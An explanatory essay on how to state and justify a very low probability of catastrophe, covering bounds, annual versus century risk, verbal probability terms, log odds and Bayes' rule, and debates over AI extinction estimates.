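# Justifying a very low probability of catastrophe

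## Stating the claim: which event, over what period, and in whose judgement

Scientists, regulators and companies sometimes have to say how likely a technology or a natural hazard is to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event with a very large loss of life. When they think the danger is small, they often give an upper limit instead of an exact figure, for instance that the chance of a new technology causing human extinction this century is "below 0.1 percent". A claim that a probability is below (or above) a stated value is a bound.

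Justifying a bound like this is partly a problem in epistemology, the study of good reasons for belief, and partly one in risk analysis, which estimates how often things go wrong and how badly. We usually check a probability by waiting and counting how often the event happens. We can't do that for an event that can happen only once and would leave nobody to count it, so the justification has to rest mostly on reasons available beforehand.

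Before anyone can argue about whether 0.1 percent is right, though, they need to know what the figure refers to. The sentence about the new technology leaves open what counts as the event, what period the estimate covers, and whether the number is someone's expectation or an actual frequency.

### An expectation or a rate

Most people making these claims use "probability" to mean how strongly a person expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers also call this credence. A frequency is how often an event happens in a series of comparable cases. If 3 in 10,000 patients get a rash from a drug, the frequency is 0.03 percent, and anyone who doubts it can recount the patients. Nobody has a similar series of civilizations that each built the same technology, so a number for human extinction is a personal probability, whatever data went into it.

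A probability estimate does draw on data, usually by comparison with past cases. The set of cases someone picks is called the reference class, and the choice can change the estimate a lot. A new technology looks safer when compared with every invention in history than when compared with the few that could kill millions of people.

One outcome can hardly refute a personal probability this low. If humanity reaches the year 2101, a person who said 0.1 percent and a person who said 10 percent will both feel vindicated. Given enough cases, outsiders can check whether a person is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the person's stated probabilities imply. If a well-calibrated person assigns a probability of 0.1 percent to each of 10,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen.

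Odds express the same quantity in another form. The odds against an event are the probability that it does not happen divided by the probability that it does. For 0.1 percent that is 0.999 divided by 0.001, or 999 to 1. (Taking the logarithm of the odds makes very small probabilities easier to compare.)

A claim that gives a personal probability should also say whose it is and whether it takes other people's disagreement into account, because one person can reasonably give both kinds of figure. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, said his independent impression was that the probability of a catastrophe from AI was above 50 percent. All things considered, including the disagreement of other informed people, he put it at 10 to 20 percent.

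### The event

"Extinction" is narrower than "catastrophe". Every extinction is a catastrophe, so if the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1 percent, the probability of extinction is too. But a low probability of extinction doesn't imply a low probability of catastrophe, since someone can think extinction is nearly out of the question and still expect the same technology to kill a tenth of humanity. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave separate estimates for such events. He put roughly 50 percent on humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and roughly 20 percent on human extinction as a result of building it. Either number could correctly be quoted as his probability of "doom", but it would tell the listener little without naming the event.

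Christiano's figures are also conditional on people building powerful AI. Adding or removing a condition can change a small probability by a factor of ten or more without any change of opinion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain technology is built this century, and a 1 percent chance that it causes extinction if it is. Her overall probability of extinction from that technology is 0.1 percent. She can truthfully report either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and two people who heard different figures could argue about them without actually disagreeing.

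The estimate also depends on what precautions it assumes. "Below 0.1 percent" may mean that the technology is safe as it stands, or that it is dangerous but governments will step in before a catastrophe happens. If a government takes the estimate to mean that the technology is safe when it actually assumes intervention, that government may decide not to step in.

The word "causes" also needs defining. If two states go to war over who controls the technology and the war kills everyone, people can say that the technology caused it or that it didn't, but they should decide which before they give a probability.

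### The period

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p* and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − *p*)^100, so the chance of a catastrophe during the century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that is about 9.5 percent. Conversely, a risk of 0.1 percent over a whole century is equivalent to about 0.001 percent a year, or 1 in 100,000.

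| The claim | Chance in a year | Chance in a decade | Chance in a century | Odds against, over the century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 9.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 percent a decade | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | about 99 to 1 |
| 0.1 percent a century | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 |

Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years closely approximates the total probability only while that total is small. At 0.1 percent a year, it gives 10 percent over a century, close to the correct 9.5 percent. At 1 percent a year, it gives 100 percent, while the correct figure is about 63 percent.

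This trap also arises in policy work. In their 2006 report on the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern and his team included an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year in their discount rate, the rate at which they gave less weight to later years. If even a risk this small stayed constant, civilization would have less than 1 chance in 20,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful, especially for a technology that does not exist yet. Its risk may be zero for decades and then be concentrated in a short period. If a century's 0.1 percent risk falls entirely within one decade, the annual risk in that decade is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the century's average.

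The phrase "this century" covers less time the later it is used. In December 2026 it means about 74 more years, and in 2076 it will mean 24. Someone who believes the risk is steady and says 0.1 percent now should say roughly 0.03 percent in 2076. Repeating 0.1 percent then would be a change of mind, because the same bound over fewer years implies a higher annual risk. Stating an end date avoids the problem.

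### Adding up the routes

A technology could cause extinction in several ways. Suppose an analyst lists ten and gives each a probability of 0.05 percent over the century. Each is below the 0.1 percent bound, but if they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9995^10, or 0.499 percent, about five times the bound.

However the ten routes depend on each other, the chance that at least one happens lies between the largest of their separate chances (0.05 percent here) and the sum of those chances (0.5 percent). It is near the lower limit only if the routes nearly always occur together, for example because all ten need the same rare failure first. An analyst who relies on such a failure to justify a lower total should name it.

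Without such an argument, bounding the total probability requires a tighter bound on each route. To keep the sum for ten equally likely routes under 0.1 percent, the analyst has to show that each one is under 0.01 percent. An expert who takes ten routes one at a time and shows that each is below 0.1 percent has shown only that the total is below 1 percent.

The list of routes to extinction may also be incomplete. In a 2015 catalogue of twelve global risks, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put 0.1 percent on "unknown consequences" over the next hundred years, ten times what they put on synthetic biology or on nanotechnology. Their figure is a guess, and it covers dangers of every origin, so it can't be applied to a single technology. But on their numbers, unknown consequences alone would rule out a claim that the risk from all causes is below 0.1 percent. A bound on "extinction from this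 technology" has to leave some room for routes that nobody has described, so it is a much stronger claim than a bound on "extinction by these ten routes".

### Why "negligible" cannot be checked

Many people avoid all this arithmetic by using a word. The risk is "negligible", they say, or "very low", or "remote".

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives the classic warning against stating a probability only in words. In an estimate of March 1951, Kent and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked him what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other Board members, all of whom had agreed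 to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, a sixteenfold difference in odds.

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion piece to Kent's article, surveyed the same vocabulary and found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about the other expressions.

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reported on a far larger test, an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread, although it officially means 40 to 50 percent in British intelligence analysis. The lowest phrases matter more for very small risks, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated their figures from Kucharski's data. "Almost no chance", the lowest of the 19, had a median of 2 percent,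 and the middle 80 percent of answers ran from 1 to 10 percent. "Highly unlikely" and "remote chance" both had a median of 5 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers for each ran from 1 to 20 percent.

About nine in ten readers took "almost no chance" to mean 1 percent or more, at least ten times the bound in the example. The form of the question may partly explain this. As Kucharski explained in *CAPphrase*, the dataset's page, the quiz asked for a number from 0 to 100. People tend to choose round numbers on that scale, and more than half of the answers were multiples of 10. The participants were volunteers, mostly British or American and highly educated, which if anything should have helped them interpret the phrase. An earlier survey of 123 people, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), found the same median of 2 percent for "almost no chance".

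Kent tried to define probability words with a chart that gave a percentage to each of five phrases. His lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", meant 7 percent, give or take 5. Only "impossibility" came below that, so he had no phrase for a risk of 0.1 percent. The University of Illinois page describes a later study in which 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale did not use it when they read sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

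European drug regulators define words for even lower probabilities. On their scale, a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014, *Words or numbers?*). The official meaning of "rare" is thus almost exactly "below 0.1 percent". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled the studies in which lay people gave a numerical estimate for "rare". The average was 10 percent, a hundred times the top of the official range, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 80 percent.

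People also make mistakes when they turn numbers into words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010) asked patients which of the official words described a risk of 1 in 4,000. Only 24 percent chose the correct word, "rare", while 34 percent chose "uncommon", the next grade up.

Giving a number reduces this problem but does not remove it. The 2026 review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients on statins. Those who read "rare" estimated the risk at 18.0 percent on average, and those who read the numerical equivalent still estimated it at 2.1 percent. Büchter and colleagues found the same pattern across ten trials: people overestimated the risk either way, but by less when they had a number. A number also fixes what the author claimed, so others can check how well calibrated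 the author's estimates are. An author who wrote "negligible" can later claim to have meant 0.001 percent or 3 percent, depending on what happened.

"Negligible" has a second fault that "rare" does not. It says both that a probability is small and that the risk can be ignored, and whether a risk can be ignored depends on the stakes. Two people can therefore agree on the probability but disagree about whether the risk is negligible. Most people would ignore a 0.1 percent chance of a headache, but a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

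Kent partly accepted the objection that numbers give guesses a bogus precision. He threw out his first chart, which had eleven grades, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. For events whose odds nobody could estimate, he kept the word "possible", with no adjective in front. Someone who cannot estimate the odds of extinction can honestly do the same, but cannot then call the risk "negligible", because that is a claim about the odds.

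### A complete statement

Kent had one more complaint, about verbs such as "appears" and "seems", which let a writer give an estimate without owning it. "The risk appears negligible" has this fault along with the others, since it does not tell the reader to whom the risk appears so. He wanted every important judgement to be "unmistakably ours". For the claim about the new technology, a version that meets his demand and settles the other open points might read:

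> As of December 2026, I put the probability that this technology causes the death of every human being before the end of 2100 below 0.1 percent. This is the total for all routes, including deliberate misuse, wars over the technology, and routes nobody has described yet. It allows for the chance that nobody ever builds the technology, and for the precautions I expect governments to take.

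## Comparing odds of 99 to 1, 999 to 1 and 999,999 to 1

Anyone who puts a risk "below 0.1 percent" is claiming odds of more than 999 to 1 against it, about ten times the 99 to 1 implied by "below 1 percent". Few readers would notice much difference between the two claims, because both numbers are tiny and less than one percentage point apart.

| Probability | Odds against | Distance from even odds, in bits |
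|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | 13.3 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 to 1 | 19.9 |

The last column gives the log odds, which is the base-2 logarithm of the odds, in bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds, so 3 bits means 8 to 1 and 10 bits means 1,024 to 1. Dividing a small probability by ten adds about 3.3 bits, so going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds about as much as going from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. On this scale, odds of 999,999 to 1 are twice as far from even odds as 999 to 1.

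Percentages make these differences look small because all very small probabilities fall between 0 and 1 percent. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, compares two drops of about one percentage point. The drop from 11 percent to 10 percent is 0.15 bits, while the drop from 1 percent to one in a million is 13.3 bits.

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good argued against measuring evidence by subtracting one probability from another. He gave three increases of a quarter: from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 1, and from 0.9 to 1.15. Subtraction treats them as equal, though the second ends in certainty and the third is impossible.

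Log odds measure how much evidence a claim needs, but subtracting probabilities is still the right way to work out how much is at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the expected deaths from 80 million to 8 million. Cutting it again, from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent, prevents just under 8 million more. Justifying the second cut takes about three times as many bits of evidence as the first, though it saves a ninth as many expected lives.

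### Risk and safety are one claim

The probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1, so a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is the same claim as a 99.9 percent chance of no catastrophe. In log odds, rewording the claim this way only changes the sign, from about −10 bits for catastrophe to about +10 bits for no catastrophe.

"I put the risk below 0.1 percent" sounds cautious and "I am more than 99.9 percent sure this won't happen" sounds bold, but they make the same claim. Anyone who would hesitate to say the second shouldn't say the first. A person who is 99.9 percent sure of extinction is just as far from even odds, 10 bits in the other direction.

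No finite amount of evidence can move a probability between 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1, because both lie infinitely many bits from even odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, concluded that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. Mathematicians need 0 for contradictions and 1 for statements that are true by logic alone, so his point holds best for claims about the physical world, such as the claim that a new technology poses zero risk.

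### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone along this scale. It is simplest in odds:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person assigns to a claim before counting the evidence, and it determines the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

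Alan Turing explained the rule with an example about heart failure in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper on codebreaking that he wrote during the Second World War and that appeared in typeset form in 2015. He supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the others. He called these figures "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If a man died in bed, how likely is it that he died of heart failure?

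In a hypothetical group of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, eight of them in bed, and 48 die of other causes, 12 of them in bed. Among the men who die in bed, the odds of heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 percent. The rule gives the same answer without these counts. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3.

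Turing then added two more facts: the man's father died of heart failure (likelihood ratio 2.4) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (likelihood ratio 10). All three ratios multiply to 64, and 64 times the prior odds of 1/4 gives 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. In log odds, the multiplication becomes addition. The prior is −2 bits and the three facts add 1.4, 1.3 and 3.3 bits, for a total of +4 bits, or 16 to 1.

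Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the facts are independent, both among men whose hearts failed and among the rest. If men with any illness tend to move their beds downstairs and then die in them, sleeping downstairs and dying in bed overlap as evidence, and the calculation counts the overlap twice.

Turing's codebreaking example starts from much longer odds. Three messages arrive in a new cipher, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th, and the codebreaker has to judge whether this is a rule of the cipher or a coincidence. Turing put the prior probability of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000 and explained how he got it. He multiplied a guessed 1 in 500 chance that a cipher would fix two neighbouring letters at all, a guessed 1 in 15 chance that they would be the 17th and 18th, and a 1 in 676 chance of this particular pair out of the 26 × 26 possible ones.

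If there is no rule, a message has V and G in those places once in 676 times. If there is a rule, it always does. Each message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 676, or 9.4 bits. Turing combined the three in one calculation, but taking them one at a time shows how differently percentages and bits behave:

| | Odds of a rule | Probability | Log odds in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 5,000,000 to 1 against | 0.00002% | −22.3 |
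| After one message | about 7,400 to 1 against | 0.014% | −12.9 |
| After two messages | about 11 to 1 against | 8.4% | −3.5 |
| After three messages | about 62 to 1 in favour | 98.4% | +5.9 |

The first and third messages are equally strong evidence, but the first raises the probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point and the third raises it by 90 points. Someone watching only the percentages would think almost nothing had happened until the end.

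The example also shows that a little evidence can overturn very long odds. Three short observations were enough to overturn odds of five million to one, because each would have been very surprising without the rule. A person who gives odds of 999,999 to 1 against a catastrophe may still have to change their mind quickly.

Turing admitted that his argument was "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed for only two possibilities. For instance, the cipher might use V and G only on that day, or it might choose among four pairs and have picked the same one three times. A likelihood ratio compares the explanations somebody has thought of, and a new explanation can change the ratio.

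Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, and he did much to popularize this way of reasoning after the war. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility". He later called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", and found that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the same term in 1878. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory*, also used log odds but measured them in decibels, like loudness.

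Turing used almost the same unit, which he named the deciban after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' worksheets were printed. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and three make a bit. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, judged that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that people can sense directly. He offered this as an impression, not an experimental result. If he was right, 1 percent and 0.1 percent are at least ten noticeable steps apart, while 10 percent and 11 percent are barely distinguishable.

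### The evidence needed to reach 999 to 1

The likelihood ratio needed to justify a claim equals the claimed odds against catastrophe divided by the odds the person started from. Someone who starts with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe has odds of 9 to 1 against it. To reach 999 to 1, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999/9 = 111 in favour of "no catastrophe". Someone who starts at even odds needs a ratio of 999, and someone already at 0.1 percent needs no more evidence.

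| Starting probability of the catastrophe | Ratio needed to reach 99 to 1 against | Ratio needed to reach 999 to 1 against | Ratio needed to reach 999,999 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 891 | 8,991 | about 9 million |
| 50% | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 10% | 11 | 111 | 111,111 |
| 1% | none | about 10 | 10,101 |
| 0.1% | none | none | 1,001 |

Suppose every harmless design passes a safety test, but so does one in ten dangerous designs. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the design being harmless. An engineer who starts at even odds needs three independent tests to reach odds of 999 to 1 that the design is harmless. One who starts with a 10 percent probability of danger gets close with two tests (900 to 1), and one who starts at 1 percent gets close with a single test (990 to 1). All three would report about the same risk after very different amounts of testing. If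 the same hidden flaw lets a dangerous design through all three tests, the second and third passes add no evidence.

The odds alone don't show how much evidence a claim needs. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the odds against any given ticket winning are 999,999 to 1, and anyone who knows the number of tickets can work that out without investigating the ticket. Odds of 999 to 1 against a disaster are about a thousand times weaker, but justifying them may take years of research if the disaster initially seemed as likely as not.

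A person who starts with a very low prior still has to justify the answer, because the line between prior and evidence depends partly on which facts we choose to count in the prior. Good noticed this in criminal trials. If the court starts by treating the accused as a random person in the world, the initial probability of guilt is far lower than if it starts from the fact that he lives in the village where the crime took place.

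Suppose the village has 1,000 inhabitants and one of them is certainly guilty. If we start from the village's population, the odds against the accused being guilty are 999 to 1, or about 10 bits. If we start from all eight billion people in the world, the odds against are about 33 bits, but the fact that he lives in the village then counts as about 23 bits of evidence of guilt, which brings the odds back to 999 to 1. The village prior is less extreme only because it already includes the fact that he lives there.

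A person who says "0.1 percent is simply my prior" about a new technology has usually based that figure on some facts, such as how earlier technologies turned out. Those facts need the same scrutiny as any other evidence, and they should not be counted again as new evidence for safety. I. J. Good thought it might often be easier to judge the final odds directly than to build them up from a prior. He suggested splitting the evidence into pieces, judging them separately and checking that the results agree.

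### Two meanings of "confident"

People often object that a very low probability is overconfident. Some mean that it is far from 50 percent, and others that it is far from the prior. The difference mattered a lot in one argument about AI, where the two sides used the word differently.

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog disagreed in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He multiplied the chances of several stages to get a 2.6 percent probability that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. He thought the evidence was far too weak to justify near-certainty of either doom or safety.

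In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the AI alignment researcher Max Harms replied that the blogger's own position was extreme, and arguably more confident than that of the authors the blogger was criticising, because a 2.6 percent chance of doom is a 97.4 percent chance of avoiding it. Harms was measuring confidence as distance from 50 percent.

A commenter under Harms's essay answered that many people measure a forecast's confidence by its distance from the prior, not from even odds. If somebody gave an obscure AI blogger a 55 percent chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, most people would call the forecast insanely overconfident, even though it is only 0.3 bits from even odds. But if the blogger started with a 1 in 100 million chance, the forecast is about 27 bits from the prior, and the forecaster would need remarkable evidence to justify it.

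The 2.6 percent probability amounts to odds of about 37 to 1 against doom. A person who started at even odds has moved 5.2 bits towards safety to reach it. A person who started at 0.1 percent has moved 4.7 bits towards doom, because the arguments for danger multiplied the odds of doom by 27. Both now hold the same opinion, but the first looks like a confident optimist and the second like someone the pessimists have largely won over.

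Harms agreed this was a good point and said he would ask Bentham's Bulldog which meaning he intended. The commenter predicted that he meant distance from the prior. That meaning fits the original complaint better, since Bentham's Bulldog had objected that the evidence was too weak for the conclusion.

Harms's measure is also useful. When another commenter said that the median AI expert in a large survey put the risk at about 5 percent, close to Bentham's Bulldog's figure, Harms replied that the blogger was still about "a factor of two more confident" that things would be okay. The chances of safety, 97.4 percent and 95 percent, hardly differ, but the odds are 37 to 1 and 19 to 1, so Harms was right about the factor of two. He also said that the blogger would be wiser to be a factor of two less confident, like the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at about 10 percent. But Ord's odds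 of safety are 9 to 1, which differ from the blogger's by a factor of four.

The second commenter wanted "confident" to mean how sure people are that their estimate is right. By that definition, Bentham's Bulldog would be less confident than his opponents, since he had stressed how uncertain he was about his number. Harms answered that he was using the word to mean how certain someone is about the event, not about the estimate.

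The commenter identified a real difference, even if "confidence" is a poor name for it. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a coin known to be fair with a coin that somebody suspects is biased, without knowing which side it favors. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both. Ten heads in a row would hardly change the estimate for the fair coin, but would change it a lot for the suspect one. A single probability, whether 50 percent or 0.1 percent, doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it.

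Measuring confidence by distance from the prior also raises the question of whether people can reasonably disagree just because they started with different priors. In one reply in the discussion, a defender of Harms's view imagined that Yudkowsky had a prior of 80 percent for doom and Bentham's Bulldog had one of 0.2 percent. After seeing the same evidence, they might end at 99 percent and 5 percent, which the defender considered fine. The arithmetic works, since a likelihood ratio of about 25 takes 80 percent to 99 percent and 0.2 percent to just under 5 percent. Both have moved by 4.6 bits, so they are equally confident when measured from their priors, although one expects doom and the other doesn't.

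A critic replied that gaps this large usually come from something people can argue about. He imagined a man whose best friend had been murdered. The man has had two best friends in his life, so he takes 50 percent as his prior for being murdered himself. He may call that a prior, but he got it by giving one terrible event far too much weight, and a friend could reasonably tell him so. This is Good's village again, with evidence hidden inside a starting point. It also limits what the imagined case can excuse, because two people who start at 80 percent and 0.2 percent have probably read some earlier evidence differently. (Who has to defend a prior when the evidence runs out is a separate question.)

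We can't settle what "confident" should mean from ordinary English. Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* (2024) that how confident someone must be to count as "confident" depends on context, and that the everyday word doesn't refer to probability. If a coach thinks Petra will win a race, it is natural to ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but odd to ask how confident he is that Quinn will. Goodman concludes that people have degrees of confidence only in what they think is true. He concedes that speakers differ about some of his examples, and that academics routinely use "confidence" to mean probability.

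A claim of "below 0.1 percent" is always confident in Harms's sense, since it is at least about 10 bits from even odds, but it may not be confident when measured from the prior. A critic who says that such an extreme number needs extremely strong evidence is assuming that the author started from a much higher probability, and should say what that probability is and why. The author can avoid this dispute by stating both the prior and the strength of the evidence: "I started at 10 percent, for these reasons, and I think what we have learned since is at least 111 times more probable if no catastrophe is coming than if one is." A reader who would have started at 50 percent can then see that the same evidence brings them only to odds of 111 to 1, or about 0.9 percent.

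## Is "below 0.1 percent" easier to justify than a precise figure?

Many people give a bound because they think it commits them to less than an exact figure would. An engineer who is asked for the probability that a new technology causes human extinction this century may refuse to say 0.05 percent, since she can't tell 0.05 from 0.03, but may readily say "below 0.1 percent".

She is right that the bound is logically the weaker claim, since it holds whether the probability is 0.05 percent or any other figure below 0.1 percent. Any argument that establishes the exact figure also establishes the bound, so the bound can never be harder to justify.

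Critics reply that someone who says "below 0.1 percent" has nearly as much to justify as someone who gives a precise figure. They have three reasons, which often get mixed together: that the bound covers only a small part of the probability scale, that anyone who states it must expect to be wrong at most once in a thousand such claims, and that they need evidence against every view on which the risk is higher. The third reason holds up, with some amendment, but it still leaves the bound easier to justify than the precise figure, though usually not by much.

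### A thousandth of the scale

The ranges from 0 to 0.1 percent and from 50.0 to 50.1 percent each cover a thousandth of the probability scale, and nobody would call "between 50.0 and 50.1 percent" a rough estimate. On this argument, the engineer has said that she can't be precise and then placed the probability to within a tenth of a percentage point.

The ranges from 0 to 0.1 percent and from 50.0 to 50.1 percent are equally wide only in percentage points. In log odds, the range from 50.0 to 50.1 percent is less than a hundredth of a bit wide, while the range below 0.1 percent has no lower end. "Below 0.1 percent" therefore includes one in a million, one in a trillion and everything smaller.

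The width of a range is a poor guide to how hard it is to justify. A critic who infers that a claim is hard to justify because its range is narrow has to assume that the probability was equally likely to fall in any thousandth of the scale, and nobody thinks that about the chance of winning a lottery. An exact figure inside the range is also narrower than the range on every scale, so the critic's argument can't show that the two are equally hard to justify.

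People sometimes offer "below 0.1 percent" as a modest way of saying they have no idea. This is a mistake, because someone with no idea has no reason to pick the bottom of the scale.

### One error in a thousand claims

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for the second reason in *On Overconfidence*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. An online calculator had invited people to enter their own estimates of the risk from AI. The lowest probability it offered for dangerous superintelligence within a century was 0.01 percent, and several people complained that they wanted to enter one in a million or less.

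Alexander answered that anyone who claims a one in a million chance of being wrong should expect about one error in a million similar statements. At 25 predictions to a page, a million would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. For a claim of 0.1 percent, a thousand predictions would fill 40 pages. They would still all have to be about the next century's technology and as difficult as the one about extinction, with only about one mistake among them.

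Yudkowsky (2008) set the same test earlier, in *Infinite Certainty*. To claim 99.99 percent confidence, a person should be able to make 10,000 independent statements of the same sort and be wrong about once. He thought "2 + 2 = 4" might pass but doubted that "53 is a prime number" would, because anyone making 10,000 statements of that sort would make more than one mistake.

But a person can check that 53 is prime in a few seconds, by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. In an anecdote from the same debate, one man agreed to pay another $100 if 7 was not prime, and then made the same deal for 11, 13 and a string of other numbers. He refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but he accepted 51, which is 3 times 17, and lost his money. The problem with the long list was that he grew careless as the game went on, which is no reason to doubt what he said about 7.

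The pseudonymous writer komponisto generalized this objection in *Advancing Certainty* (2010). Making a million statements, one every ten seconds, would take months without sleep, so we imagine ourselves making errors. Komponisto instead imagined programming everything you believe about the world into a computer and giving it the evidence from thousands of cases. Any wrong answers would then come from flaws in your beliefs rather than from tiredness, and if you expect such flaws, you should have a reason.

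One commenter wasn't reassured. He thought that if a godlike being made a million copies of him and asked each copy one question, he would be much too confident in tens of thousands of cases. This is a good reason of the kind komponisto asked for, because people who say they are almost certain are wrong far more often than they expect. But it concerns people in general, and a strong argument about the case at hand may outweigh it.

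The hardest problem is deciding which claims are comparable. Another commenter asked whether anyone could say "I will not win the lottery" a million times without being wrong once. If every statement is about a lottery ticket with odds of one in 100 million, there is a 99 percent chance that all of them are right. If the statements have to be about a million unrelated subjects, each with its own reasoning, hardly anyone could avoid an error, even though the ticket's chance of winning is the same. There is no agreed list of claims comparable to one about extinction, so the test gives no definite result.

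Alexander did have some evidence that people claim odds of 999 to 1 too freely. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website LessWrong, about 80 were at least 99.9 percent certain that our galaxy contains other intelligent aliens, and about 170 were at least 99.9 percent certain that it doesn't. Whichever group is right, at least about a third of these 250 people are wrong. They all answered the same question, so their answers are far from 250 independent tests. But the survey does show that many people can feel entitled to such odds on opposite sides of a question.

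The bound is still easier to justify than the exact figure. An author who says 0.05 percent expects one error in 2,000 claims, which is stricter than the bound's limit of one in 1,000. An exact figure can also be too high. If an author gives 0.05 percent to each of 10,000 independent events and none of them happens, the figures were probably too high, because accurate ones would leave less than a 1 percent chance of that result. The same result is consistent with having said "below 0.1 percent" each time.

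### Every view on which the risk is higher

Alexander's essay also makes an argument that doesn't need a thousand claims. One commenter had put the probability of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Alexander asked him to consider a 1 percent chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1 percent chance that those people then build such an AI. That route alone would then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, at least a hundred times the commenter's total.

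Alexander added that the commenter had committed himself to a less than one-in-a-million chance that the engineering ever succeeds. This overstates the commitment, because only the product of the two chances has to be that low. The commenter could expect the engineering to succeed but deny that it would lead to AI. He still has to deny one or the other very firmly, though, and he may never have thought about either.

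The same arithmetic applies when people are unsure which view of a technology is right. Imagine an analyst choosing between two views. On the one she prefers, the technology has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. On its rival, the chance is 2 percent. She gives the first view 90 percent of her confidence and the second 10 percent. Her own probability of extinction is the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each view is to be right:

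> 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0020009, or about 0.2 percent

That is twice the bound, even though she is 90 percent sure of a view on which the risk is a thousandth of the bound. Nearly all of the 0.2 percent comes from the rival view, which she thinks is probably wrong, so only evidence against that view can lower the total much. If she became convinced that her preferred view implied one in a billion instead of one in a million, her total would still be 0.2 percent.

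She can truthfully say "the risk is probably below 0.1 percent" if by "the risk" she means the figure she would adopt on learning which view is right. This is easy to confuse with her own probability of catastrophe, which is not below 0.1 percent. A government deciding whether to permit the technology needs her own probability. If it approved a thousand unrelated technologies on evidence like hers, it should expect about two to end in disaster.

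The table shows how much weight a rival view can have before the author's own probability reaches 0.1 percent.

| Probability of extinction on the rival view | Most weight it can have if the preferred view implies almost no risk | Odds needed against the rival view | Most weight it can have if the preferred view implies 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 5.3% |
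| 2% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 499 to 1 | 0.1% |

The author needs strong reasons only against views on which the risk is much higher than 0.1 percent, not against every view with a higher figure. A view on which the risk is 0.2 percent, for example, can be as likely as not. Some of the high-risk views may have been implausible from the start, and one good measurement can count against many high-risk views at once.

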